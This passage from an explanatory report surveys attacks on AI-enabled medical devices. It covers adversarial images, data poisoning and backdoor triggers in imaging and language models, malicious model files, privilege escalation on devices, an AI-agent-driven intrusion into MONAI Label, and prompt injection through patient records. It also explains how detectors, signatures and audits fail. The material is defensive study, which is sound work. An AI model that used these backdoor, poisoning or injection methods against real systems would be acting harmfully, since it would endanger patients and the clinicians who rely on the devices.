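Swapping in a healthy patient's scan or editing the report is simpler than calculating an adversarial example. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in *Science* that fraudsters would probably try swapping scans first.

The main reason to use an adversarial change instead of a simpler method is that the attacker may control the image but not the result. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its own model classifies the mole as malignant. A dishonest dermatologist takes the photograph but cannot edit the insurer's report. Submitting a photograph of another patient's mole works until the insurer starts checking identity. Such checks are feasible because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial change leaves those identifying features in place. If the dermatologist picks borderline moles,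 on which experts disagree, a human audit may not help much either.

A company running a drug trial could have a similar motive to alter the scans taken after treatment. An insurer could also have a motive to alter scans, so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. These adversarial attacks are hypothetical, but medical fraud already occurs. In one case cited in the 2018 paper, a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

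The objection is stronger when the aim is to injure a patient. An adversarial example leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan can overrule the model. A swapped scan misleads both the radiologist and the model. An attacker who can do either would therefore usually do better to swap the scan if a radiologist will read it. Adversarial examples are more worrying where no clinician looks at the image, as with IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to work without a clinician interpreting the retinal photograph.

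### Training the model to resist

According to Mitra and colleagues, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists these attacks, under the name "model evasion", among the risks manufacturers should consider. The best-established defence inside the model is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. In the notation above, the developer chooses θ to minimise the average of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause.

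Goodfellow and colleagues showed early on that training a network on adversarial examples could make it more resistant to attack. On handwritten digits, this adversarial training cut the network's error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, so the defence does not always reduce it.

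Adversarial training works less well on harder images and against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the multi-step attack, then tested them against an attacker who knew the finished network's parameters. Accuracy was above 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, it was 64% against transferred attacks. Later methods have improved on these 2017 results, but the gap between simple and realistic images is relevant to medicine. They also found that a network needs to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images, which is a drawback for a handheld scanner.

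The medical evidence on adversarial training is mixed. The 2026 cancer imaging review concludes that it rarely restores the original performance and often reduces overall accuracy. However, *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* cites 96.61% accuracy after adversarial training for the vision transformer that the one-step attack had reduced to 27.38%. That result calls for caution because it is higher than the model's original accuracy on clean images. A model can learn to resist the attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Han and colleagues note that adversarial training protects only against known methods.

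*SafeMed-R1* (2025) uses a more informative test, comparing a normally trained medical vision-language model with an adversarially trained version on clean images and under a range of attacks. Training a model to resist misleading captions may do little harm to its general performance, since the versions of *Aloe-Vision* trained this way performed almost identically to the standard versions on ordinary benchmarks. Training on bone fracture images also helped with other specialties, although this does not show whether it improves resistance to altered pixels.

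### Filtering the input

A filter is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the model. This is attractive for a device already on sale because the model doesn't need retraining. Dietrich and McShannon tried three versions. All three blur the image in some way, and two also average the results from several randomly altered copies.

The filters lowered the Dice score on clean images by at most 0.003. Against the speckle attack, the best filter raised the score from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering about 36% of the drop the attack had caused. No filter made a statistically significant difference against the texture attack, though with only 31 images the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

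Ghosh and colleagues also found that filters helped only partly, reducing their attack's score from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a specialised medical model. Other evidence suggests detecting altered images and rejecting them instead. *LatAtk*, a 2025 paper, reports an earlier finding that attacks on medical images need smaller changes than attacks on everyday photographs, but are easier to detect because the changes extend well outside the diseased area. The background attack makes all its changes outside that area, so a detector might work better against it than a filter.

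The attacker in the ultrasound study didn't know about the filters. One who did could include the filter in the calculation and search for changes that survive it. The 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues cites several promising defences that hid the gradients attackers use to work out how to alter an image, and other researchers quickly broke them. A filter is worth adding if it barely reduces performance on clean images, but a test against an attacker who doesn't know about it is weak evidence that it can be relied on.

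### Proving that no small change will work

Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. The proof is short for the linear model above. An ε of 0.01 can move the score by at most 1.0, so any scan that scores above 1.0 or below −1.0 will keep its label, even if the attacker knows every weight.

The calculation is much harder for deep networks. One common method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no change below a certain size could reverse the result. Dietrich and McShannon note that providing this guarantee reduces accuracy and requires more computing. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues found that such guarantees existed only for small datasets or for models that were not accurate enough. Han and colleagues nevertheless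 called for proofs of this kind for ECG models, as researchers had proposed for aviation.

A guarantee for changes up to 0.01 does not cover a change of 0.02, a visible patch or a swapped scan. It also leaves out the images closest to the decision threshold. In the linear example, the scan that scored 0.7 gets no guarantee, and doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on borderline scans like it.

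## How training data and model files are corrupted

An attacker can also corrupt the model itself, which the attacks described so far leave unchanged. Before training, they can corrupt the data the model learns from (data poisoning). After training, they can alter the stored parameters, the file of numbers that the device loads. They can also tamper with an update, the package that delivers a new version to devices already in use.

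These attacks need different kinds of access. A radiology technician who contributes scans to a training collection can poison it without access to the developer's computers. Altering a model's parameters requires access to the model file or to a public site from which the developer downloads it. Tampering with an update is harder but can affect every customer at once. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical scenario to estimate that one compromised supplier of a medical foundation model, a large general model that others adapt, could affect 50 to 200 institutions.

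### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Poisoning can simply make a model less accurate. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (2025) tested this on a model that several participants trained together on heart traces. With the largest share of malicious participants tested, accuracy fell from 88.87% to 33.87%. Any developer who tested that model on correctly labelled traces would notice the drop.

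A backdoor is much harder to notice. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a label of their choice. In the notation used earlier for adversarial examples, training then looks for parameters θ that

minimise Σ L(θ, x, y) over the clean images + Σ L(θ, B(x), t) over the poisoned images

Here B(x) is an image with the trigger added and t is the attacker's label. The two sums hardly conflict, because the trigger never appears in the clean images. The model can learn to classify ordinary scans well and to output t when the trigger is present.

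Clinical validation tests the model on patient images that the developer kept out of training. If none of those images contain the trigger, validation measures only how the model performs without it. A larger trial has the same limitation, because an unusual trigger is very unlikely to appear by chance and only the attacker knows what to look for.

The attacker must also add the trigger to a patient's scan, unless the trigger is a characteristic some patients already have. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, so that the model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Reporting validation results for each group could reveal the errors, but they might look like a familiar disparity in care.

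### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned a public set of 4,708 chest X-rays. The trigger was a bright square, three pixels wide, near one corner. With 1% of the images (about 47) poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer on 98.9% of test images with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for a model trained on clean data.

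Poisoning 10% of the images raised the trigger's success rate to 100% but cut average accuracy to 75.6%, so poisoning too many images may lead to the attack being detected. The X-rays were 28 pixels wide, far smaller than those radiologists read, so the experiment is better evidence of how backdoors behave than of how many images an attacker would need to poison in a real product.

Abtahi and colleagues conclude from a review of 41 studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, and that the absolute number matters more than the share of the dataset. If they are right, collecting more clean data would do little to protect the model.

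Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the team's hospital system. The usual open-source medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

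This attack doesn't need a trigger. A patient or doctor can get the false answer by asking an ordinary question about the poisoned topic, and a benchmark can miss it if its questions cover other topics. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) similarly found that scores on standard medical tests barely changed when attackers poisoned fine-tuning, the later, smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task.

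Alber's team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

### Changing the finished model

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can corrupt it without tampering with its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) showed that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights can insert false biomedical facts. The researchers validated the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

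The altered file can also be a small add-on. Developers often adapt a foundation model by leaving its parameters unchanged and learning a "prompt", a short series of numbers placed before the name of each possible diagnosis. Prompts are easy to share, and in *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who trains them as a paid service or publishes them on a public site.

The researchers trained each prompt on 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of the data. The trigger combined faint noise, at most 8 of 255 grey levels, with a small patch in the corner of the image. The table gives the results for MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays. The last column shows how well the trigger worked after they repaired the prompt.

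| Dataset | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Trigger success | Trigger success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |

The drop on MIMIC is large, but a hospital would need a clean prompt for comparison to recognise it, since even a clean prompt for another model, BioMedCLIP, scored only 35.1% on that dataset. The 5% figure understates the attacker's power, because this attacker, unlike someone who can only slip images into a dataset, controls the training and can tune the prompt and the trigger to work together.

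The backdoor can still work when transferred to another model. MedCLIP's prompt and trigger were almost as effective on BioMedCLIP as an attack built for it directly. The attack was considerably weaker when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP.

To repair a prompt, the defender trains a new one on a small set of clean, labelled images, while also training it to differ from the suspect prompt. This worked better than blurring or compressing the images in most tests, but often left a usable backdoor. On BioMedCLIP, the trigger still worked on 54.4% of the COVID images. The researchers have not tested the repair against an attacker who plans for it.

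Updates give an attacker another chance to compromise a device that had not been tampered with when it went on sale. Even careful testing of the new version will not protect the device if someone swaps the file between the developer's final test and the download.

### Shared training and devices that keep learning

Hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records, which is called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends the changed parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round. This protects privacy, but nobody else can inspect the data behind a hospital's contribution.

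A plain average gives one dishonest participant a lot of influence. Suppose four hospitals each send a change of +0.1 to a parameter and a fifth sends −0.9. The average is (4 × 0.1 − 0.9) ÷ 5 = −0.1, so the fifth hospital has reversed the direction of the update.

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated backdoor attacks on a model that five participants trained together. With plain averaging, the trigger worked on 99.93% of bowel-tissue images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84.74% without the attack to 18.69%. A model that gave the attacker's answer to every image would also have a perfect trigger score, so this looks more like a broken model than a hidden backdoor.

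The results are more worrying for FedProx, a method that keeps each participant's copy close to the shared model. The trigger worked 51% to 56% of the time. Accuracy on the same kind of images stayed at about 76%, almost exactly what it was without the attack, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a calculation that limits the effect of outliers, such as the median. In the example above, the median change is +0.1, so the fifth hospital's value has no effect. Robust aggregation works less well against an attacker who keeps every change within the normal range and repeats the attack over many rounds. An honest hospital with unusual patients may also send changes that are outliers, and if the server discards them, the model may learn less about rare diseases.

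Attackers can also corrupt devices that keep learning after deployment, because the data these devices collect in use becomes training data. If a glucose app retrained itself on its user's readings, an attacker who falsified those readings for a few weeks could cause the model to keep making mistakes after the attack ended. The validation done before sale would provide little evidence of how the retrained model performed.

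People who correct a model's answers can also poison it. Abtahi and colleagues describe an insider who gives false feedback to a clinical language model until it favours certain drugs. They estimate that this would take 6 to 12 months to detect because it would resemble ordinary variation between doctors. Comparing the current model with older versions might reveal the change sooner, but a gradual shift could still pass for legitimate learning.

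### Model files that run code

A model's parameters are numbers, but some file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the software objects that held them. Python's pickle format is the main example. A program that loads a pickle file follows the instructions inside it, so an attacker can write instructions that run malicious code. The code runs as soon as the file is loaded, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

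PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relied on pickle by default for years. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* calls this "inherently unsafe" and announces that version 2.6 and later will by default restrict what a file can load.

MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI), an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, has had several flaws of this kind. *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, reports that loading a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) could run code. Developers often download checkpoints to save training time. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) describes a similar flaw in how MONAI handled certain data entries. Both flaws score 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

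Other advisories concern path traversal, in which a downloaded archive places files outside the folder meant for it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Monai package* lists a flaw from 2025 that could let an attacker write files wherever they chose. OSV's *CVE-2026-21851* describes another in a function that downloads ready-made model packages.

| Class of flaw | Where it was in MONAI | Possible result | Fix |
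|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading | Checkpoints and data entries | Attacker's code runs | Version 1.5.1 |
| Unsafe loading | Array files and the Auto3DSeg tool | Attacker's code runs | Version 1.6.0 |
| Path traversal | Unpacking of downloaded archives | Files land in the wrong place | Version 1.5.1, then a later fix for the second flaw |
| Command injection | The nnU-Net app | Attacker's commands run | Version 1.6.0 |

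The fixes appear in MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.1* and *What’s new in 1.6.0*, except for the later path traversal fix, which OSV records. The same mistakes kept appearing in different parts of the code. When the 2025 advisory reported unsafe model loading, MONAI already loaded models safely elsewhere in its code. In the 2026 case, similar download functions already had the protection that the vulnerable one lacked.

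These advisories do not show that any authorised device is vulnerable, since a manufacturer may use MONAI only during development. Even then, malicious code on a developer's computer would run with the privileges of the program that opened the file, and could reach the training data, the parameters and the next update.

### What the defences miss

Provenance records show where each training image came from, who labelled it and who changed it. Manufacturers already keep some of these records for quality control. *AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer* (Makhlouf, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists quality-system requirements for a model that reads tissue slides, including rules for selecting samples, training records for the people who label them, and version control.

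Such records can reveal images with no known source or help to find everything a dishonest employee handled, but they cannot show whether an authorised person entered a false label. Pathologists often disagree about the slides in the lung cancer study, especially near the cut-offs that guide treatment, so a deliberately false label there could be mistaken for an honest opinion.

A developer can protect the finished file with a digital signature, made with a secret key. The device then uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the file since. It has to check before loading the file, because a malicious pickle file runs its code during loading. A signature doesn't help if the poisoning happened before signing, if an attacker steals the key, or if the supplier is the attacker, like the dishonest prompt seller in *BAPLe++*, who could sign every file. The device should also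 refuse old versions, because their signatures remain valid even when the files have known flaws.

Safer file formats store a model's parameters without executable code. MONAI, for example, replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format, in Auto3DSeg, though users can switch pickle back on. These formats do not prevent tampering with the parameters, so the language model with 1.1% of its weights altered could still be stored in such a file.

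Trigger detection looks for the backdoor. Tamang combined two methods that examine how the network responds internally to the training images in each class. One, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups and flags a group that is unusually small. On the chest X-rays, it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms on clean data.

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10, the set of everyday photographs, when Tamang poisoned 10% of it. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images, and the other method did little better than chance, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang thinks clustering probably failed because it ignores any group larger than 35% of its class. Each of the ten classes starts with 5,000 images, so adding 5,000 poisoned images to one class makes them half of it. At 5% poisoning they made up a third of the class, just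 under the cut-off, and clustering caught 96% of them.

Detection may be even harder for other kinds of model. Khan and colleagues found that images with their trigger did not form a single group, because part of the backdoor was in the prompt. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found existing detectors ineffective on models that outline objects in images, a common task in medical imaging. In one test, a detector found only 55% of the poisoned samples.

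Tamang's method also needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished device won't normally have. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of models from different vendors and having clinicians investigate disagreements. A hospital could do this without the training data, but the proposal is untested. Two products built on the same poisoned foundation model might also give the same wrong answer.

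## How an attacker gains higher privileges and takes control of a device

An attacker who takes over the computer that runs a model can change its results directly, without poisoning its training data or crafting an image to mislead it. Intruders usually have to gain that much control step by step, which is called privilege escalation.

### From network access to lasting control

A full takeover can involve five stages. Suppose a hospital workstation runs a model that measures the heart on ultrasound scans. An attacker first gets network access, perhaps with a stolen password for the hospital's remote login. They then gain a foothold by exploiting a flaw in a workstation program that accepts connections. This lets them run their own code, but only with that program's permissions. They use a second flaw, or a careless setting, to raise those permissions to administrator level. The attacker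 now controls the machine, including the heart measurements it reports. The last stage is persistence, which means keeping control after someone restarts the machine, changes the passwords or installs an update.

Many attacks skip a stage. An attacker standing at an ultrasound machine doesn't need the network, and if the program they break into already runs with full permissions, they control the machine immediately. Security engineers therefore try to give each program only the permissions it needs, a rule called least privilege. An attacker who breaks into such a program still has to find a second flaw to take control of the machine.

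### What each level of privilege allows

The table below describes a typical device, though designs vary. A service account is an account that a program runs under. The account with full control is called root on Linux and administrator on Windows. Windows also has an even more powerful built-in account, SYSTEM, for its core services. The update key is the secret key a manufacturer uses to sign new software so that devices will accept it.

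| Level | What the attacker can read or change | Safeguards that still stand |
|---|---|---|
| Network position | Unencrypted traffic, and messages that the receiver does not authenticate | Encryption, logins and all permissions on the device |
| Application user | The records and settings that the user's role covers | Role limits, the operating system, the model file and the logs |
| Service account | Whatever the program can use, often including the model file, its thresholds and its results | Other programs, system logs and checks that run under a different account |
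| Administrator or root | Almost everything stored or running on that machine | Records and checks on other machines, and limits built into separate hardware |
| Holder of the update key | The next software version on every device that trusts the key | Separate hardware limits, a second person's approval and a gradual release |

A service account can be more dangerous than its middle position in the table suggests. On a device that mainly runs one model, a single program may load the model, apply the thresholds and write the report. An attacker with that program's account could change a diagnosis without root access. Root access would mainly help them hide the change by editing the system logs and switching off security software.

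An attacker who steals an update-signing key still has to get a signed update to the devices, for example by breaking into the manufacturer's download server. Devices that receive the malicious update will treat it as genuine.

### Unsafe program loading

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes advisories about flaws in medical equipment. In August 2025 its index, *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories*, had categories for vendor, year and topic but none for AI, so it is hard to tell how many advisories concern AI-enabled devices. The clearest public examples of escalation come from four products by Panoramic, GE HealthCare, Medtronic and Contec. The published accounts of these flaws do not involve an AI function, but AI-enabled devices share the underlying platform risks because they also run on Windows PCs and small embedded computers.

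Panoramic's imaging software has a flaw in how it loads code. Most Windows programs load some of their code from shared files, called libraries, as they run. If a program doesn't specify a library's exact location, Windows searches several folders in turn. An attacker who can put a file with the right name in one of those folders may get the program to load their code instead. That code runs with the program's privileges, which may be much higher than the attacker's own.

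CISA's *Panoramic Corporation Digital Imaging Software* describes a flaw that could let a standard user gain SYSTEM privileges. Its severity score is 7.8 under one version of the scoring system and 8.5 under a newer one. The attacker needs an account on the computer and cannot exploit the flaw remotely. When CISA published the advisory in July 2025, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

The flawed component belongs to another company, Oy Ajat, which no longer supports it. Panoramic did not recommend a specific fix. CISA's general advice was to keep such systems off the internet and behind firewalls, which makes initial access harder but does not stop a malicious employee who already has a login.

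### Escape from a restricted screen

Some devices run in kiosk mode, which hides the operating system behind a single full-screen program so that staff can use the device but not the computer inside it. The Vivid T9, a heart ultrasound machine from GE HealthCare, contains a complete Windows 10 PC that runs in kiosk mode.

The security company Nozomi Networks found a way out of the restricted screen. This gave its researchers access to a maintenance tool that was reachable only from the machine itself and was used for tasks such as changing passwords. The tool had a command injection flaw, meaning it could run text from an input field as a command. It also ran with more privileges than it needed, so the injected commands immediately had SYSTEM privileges.

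The attack worked because each safeguard depended on another one working. A flawed maintenance tool seems safe if nobody can leave the kiosk screen, and leaving that screen seems harmless if an ordinary user can do little outside it.

The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine. Nozomi Networks built a USB device that imitated a keyboard and mouse and completed the whole attack in about a minute. Patients and visitors often pass through the rooms where hospitals keep ultrasound machines. Another team had already reported a way to escape the kiosk screen in 2020.

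EchoPAC, the companion program doctors use to review scans on their own workstations, was easier to reach. An attacker with access to the hospital's internal network could run code on the workstation without credentials. The researchers found 11 vulnerabilities across the GE products they tested, and GE has released patches or other mitigations. GE's medical safety staff assessed the risk to patients as controlled, acceptable or as low as possible.

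### Weak credentials and unprotected storage

Medtronic's MyCareLink Patient Monitor sits in a patient's home and sends data from an implanted heart device to the clinic. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor*, from July 2025, describes three flaws that affect all versions of two models. One is a built-in account with an empty password, so anyone with physical access could log in. The monitor's internal storage is also unencrypted, so someone who gains access to it can read and change the files without logging in.

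The third flaw is in a service that rebuilds software objects from data without checking that the data is safe. The malicious pickle files described earlier exploit the same class of flaw. A local attacker could use the flaw in this service to crash it or gain higher privileges. An attacker might be able to log in through the account with no password and then use this flaw to take over more of the monitor, although CISA lists the two flaws separately and doesn't report that anyone has combined them.

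Medtronic considered the findings low-risk because an attacker would have to tamper with the monitor physically. That assessment is reasonable for attacks on thousands of patients at once, but less reassuring for a patient who lives with the attacker. Medtronic began sending automatic security updates in June 2025. It also advised patients to use only monitors supplied by a healthcare provider or a Medtronic representative, which guards against monitors altered before patients receive them.

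### Hidden access in the software

The software a manufacturer installs can contain a backdoor. The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside vital-signs monitor that other companies also sell under their own names. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function that tries to open a shared folder at a fixed internet address, which belongs to a university, not to Contec. Anyone who controls that address could overwrite files on the monitor. CISA found the function in all three software versions it analysed, but saw no communication beyond attempts to connect.

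Starting an update from the monitor's menu triggers the function. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-0626*, the function bypasses the monitor's network settings and turns the network connection back on if someone has disabled it. A hospital cannot rely on those settings for protection. SC Media reported that no patch was available in January 2025 and that the FDA told hospitals to unplug the monitors and use only the local monitoring features. SC Media also described a separate flaw, with a severity score of 9.3, that could let an attacker run code on the monitor by sending it specially crafted network messages.

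Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the access is most likely an insecure design rather than a hidden backdoor, but that it still puts patients and hospital networks at great risk. Contec's intent matters when a hospital decides whether to trust the company again, but much less for the immediate danger, because an outsider could misuse the function either way. Claroty's *CVE-2025-1204* describes a similar function that can run while the monitor starts up, and warns that an attacker wouldn't need to own the fixed address if they could impersonate it.

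If a hospital feeds the monitor's readings into a model that predicts deterioration, an attacker who has taken over the monitor could send the model false vital signs.

### How modest flaws combined in an infusion pump

The privileges an attacker gains on one machine can carry over to another machine that trusts it. In a well-known example from 2021 that involved no AI, researchers at the security company McAfee examined B. Braun's Infusomat Space infusion pump and the docking station that connects it to a hospital network.

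One flaw let the researchers run code on the docking station's communication module without logging in, and another let them gain root privileges there. The pump accepted configuration data from the module without checking who had sent it. The researchers could change that data while the pump was idle and make it deliver the wrong dose the next time someone used it.

None of these flaws was enough by itself to change a dose from the network. The researchers didn't need root access to the pump, because it accepted what the docking station sent. If an AI-controlled pump carries out any dose its controller requests, an attacker who compromises the controller could also change the dose without root access to the pump. This is why a pump needs its own limits on commands.

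### The MONAI Label intrusion

In September 2026 an attacker gained root access to a university server that ran MONAI Label. Research teams use this open-source program to label medical scans with help from AI models, and to train new models on the labelled scans. It is separate from the MONAI toolkit discussed earlier, though both come from the same project. Unlike the Contec monitor and the B. Braun pump, MONAI Label contains AI, but it is not an authorised medical device.

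Amazon's threat intelligence team disclosed the attack on 20 November. The attacker had used Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration testing, which is hacking that companies pay for to test their own defences. The attacker left the Cairn server open to the internet without a login. Amazon found the server on 10 September and could read the prompts and the full history of the agents' actions.

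Greig reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (2026) that the attacker gave the agents the addresses of university servers and a short instruction to "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose the methods themselves.

Most of the roughly 48-hour campaign failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. They also failed to get into another university's server after trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations over more than six hours.

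The attack on MONAI Label succeeded because a path traversal flaw let the agents write files outside the upload folder. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the developers did not yet know about it and no fix existed. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the agents went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

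The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes how the agents gained root access in a later session. They used the flaw again to leave a file where Python, the language MONAI Label runs on, would load it at start-up. They then used MONAI Label's training feature to start a new Python process, which loaded the file and gave them a root connection.

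Published reports do not describe a second flaw that raised the agents' privileges. Most likely, the university ran MONAI Label as root, so any code it started also ran as root. The Hacker News notes that the result on another server would depend on its service account's permissions. If the university had used a restricted account, the agents could probably still have taken over the program, but they would have needed another flaw to control the whole machine. The maintainers now advise users to run MONAI Label without special privileges.

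MONAI Label does not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could exploit the flaw. Turning on logins would not have removed the flaw, since an ordinary annotator's account was still enough to exploit it, as Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) points out.

Under the default setting, someone who can upload images and labels without logging in may also be able to poison the training data through the normal upload feature, without needing root access or a software flaw. The published accounts of the September attack do not describe any tampering with scans, labels or models.

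Reports differ on whether the attacker breached a second university with the same flaw. Greig writes that the attacker did, while The Hacker News reports that Amazon believes so but has not confirmed it. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China. Its report does not name the software, as Reed observes in *SecBlog Weekly 013* (2026). The evidence that it was MONAI Label is strong but circumstantial, and includes an advisory in which the program's maintainers credit Amazon's cloud division with reporting the flaw.

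### Whether a fix exists

Reports differ on whether users can install a fix, mainly because they were published on different dates. On 21 November The Hacker News correctly reported that no fixed version was available. Reed and Suriq both confirm that the maintainers released one, version 0.8.6, the next day. Suriq adds that version 0.8.8, released on 25 November, fixes two more critical flaws, so users who stopped at 0.8.6 should update again.

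The maintainers had added the fix to the public source code on 19 October, 34 days before they released a version containing it. During that time, anyone who followed changes to the code could have worked out the flaw, while most users had no fixed version to install.

On 23 November, CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-133968, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) gives its severity score as 9.8 out of 10. CISA set a deadline of 26 November for patching it, but Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes that this binds only US federal civilian agencies. The deadline therefore doesn't legally require a university or private hospital to patch the flaw.

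Updating the program does not remove an attacker who is already inside. They could have used the flaw to leave behind a login key or a scheduled task that would still work after the update. Administrators therefore also need to look for files that should not be there, and rebuilding an exposed server may be safer.

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can find and exploit a new flaw in medical imaging software with little human direction, but weaker evidence that they can defeat a well-protected device. Path traversal is an old and familiar type of flaw, MONAI Label had no login by default, and the agents failed against targets where they had to guess a password. Their speed is still a problem for defenders. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, warned that agents like these can finish an attack before many security teams have manually assessed the first alert.

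### What root access means for the model

Root access lets an attacker change the model's parameters, but changing a threshold is often easier. Suppose a heart monitor's model gives each recording a score between 0 and 1, and the device raises an alert for scores above 0.5. Of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation, 90 score above 0.5 but only 5 score above 0.99. An attacker who changes this one setting to 0.99 cuts the number of alerts for these patients from 90 to 5.

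The model file is unchanged, so its digital signature remains valid. A developer who tested the model separately would also find nothing wrong. To catch the change, the signature would have to cover the settings as well as the parameters, and the program that checks it would have to be trustworthy.

If the program that checks whether files are genuine runs on the compromised machine, the attacker can alter it to report that every file is genuine. They can also stop an alarm from sounding or make a monitoring program read a false copy of the data. The device may appear to be working better than it did before the attack because it no longer reports any errors.

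Nozomi Networks demonstrated part of this on the Vivid T9. With full privileges, its researchers removed all of the machine's Windows security protections, disrupted its normal operation and displayed a ransom demand. They also concluded that an attacker could read and alter all the patient data stored on it. They did not test an attack on an AI model, but a model file on the same computer would have had no special protection from an attacker with those privileges, unless separate hardware guarded it.

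An attacker with root access can delete or forge log entries, which makes the device's logs much less useful. Copies sent to another server before the break-in are still reliable, provided the attacker cannot reach that server. Entries sent afterwards may be false, even if the server stores them unaltered.

A hospital could test the device by giving it a scan with a known correct answer. This would reveal a crude change, such as a threshold so high that the device never raises an alert, but a more careful attacker could program the device to recognise the test scan and answer it correctly. The hospital could also run recent patient scans through a clean installation on another machine and compare the results. This check is harder to evade, although the attacker may have altered the stored scans as well.

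Some protection on the device can survive a root compromise if it relies on separate hardware. With secure boot, the device verifies the signature on its software each time it starts, using a key that even root cannot change. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep control after a restart, because the device can refuse to start altered software. Secure boot does not stop an attacker from changing the program once it is running, and in some designs it may cover the operating system but not the model or its thresholds.

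Root access also lets an attacker copy the model's parameters and use them to attack other devices that run the same model. Repairing the first device would not protect the patients who use the others.

If the model runs in the cloud, an attacker with root access on a bedside machine can falsify the data sent to the model and the results that come back, but cannot change the model for anyone else. An attacker with root access on the cloud server could affect every patient whose data passes through it.

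## How hidden instructions misdirect devices built on language models

A language model takes text as its input, so an attacker who can add text to a patient's record may be able to change the model's output without altering the model, its computer or any measurement. Researchers call this prompt injection. It takes less skill than most of the attacks described so far, because the attacker can write in plain English and doesn't have to calculate anything. The attacker can put the text in a referral letter, a free-text field or a page in a guideline library.

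### Why the model can't keep data and instructions apart

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant to summarise a patient's record. The software combines the developer's instructions, the doctor's request and the record into one sequence of text, and anything in that sequence can influence any part of the model's answer. The developer can label the record as data, or train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures make the model less likely to follow those instructions, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

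Ordinary software can guarantee that it won't run input as a command. The maintenance tool on GE HealthCare's ultrasound machine did run text from an input field as a command, but programmers have a standard repair for this type of flaw, which is to pass the text strictly as data. That repair isn't available for a language model because it has no separate channel for data.

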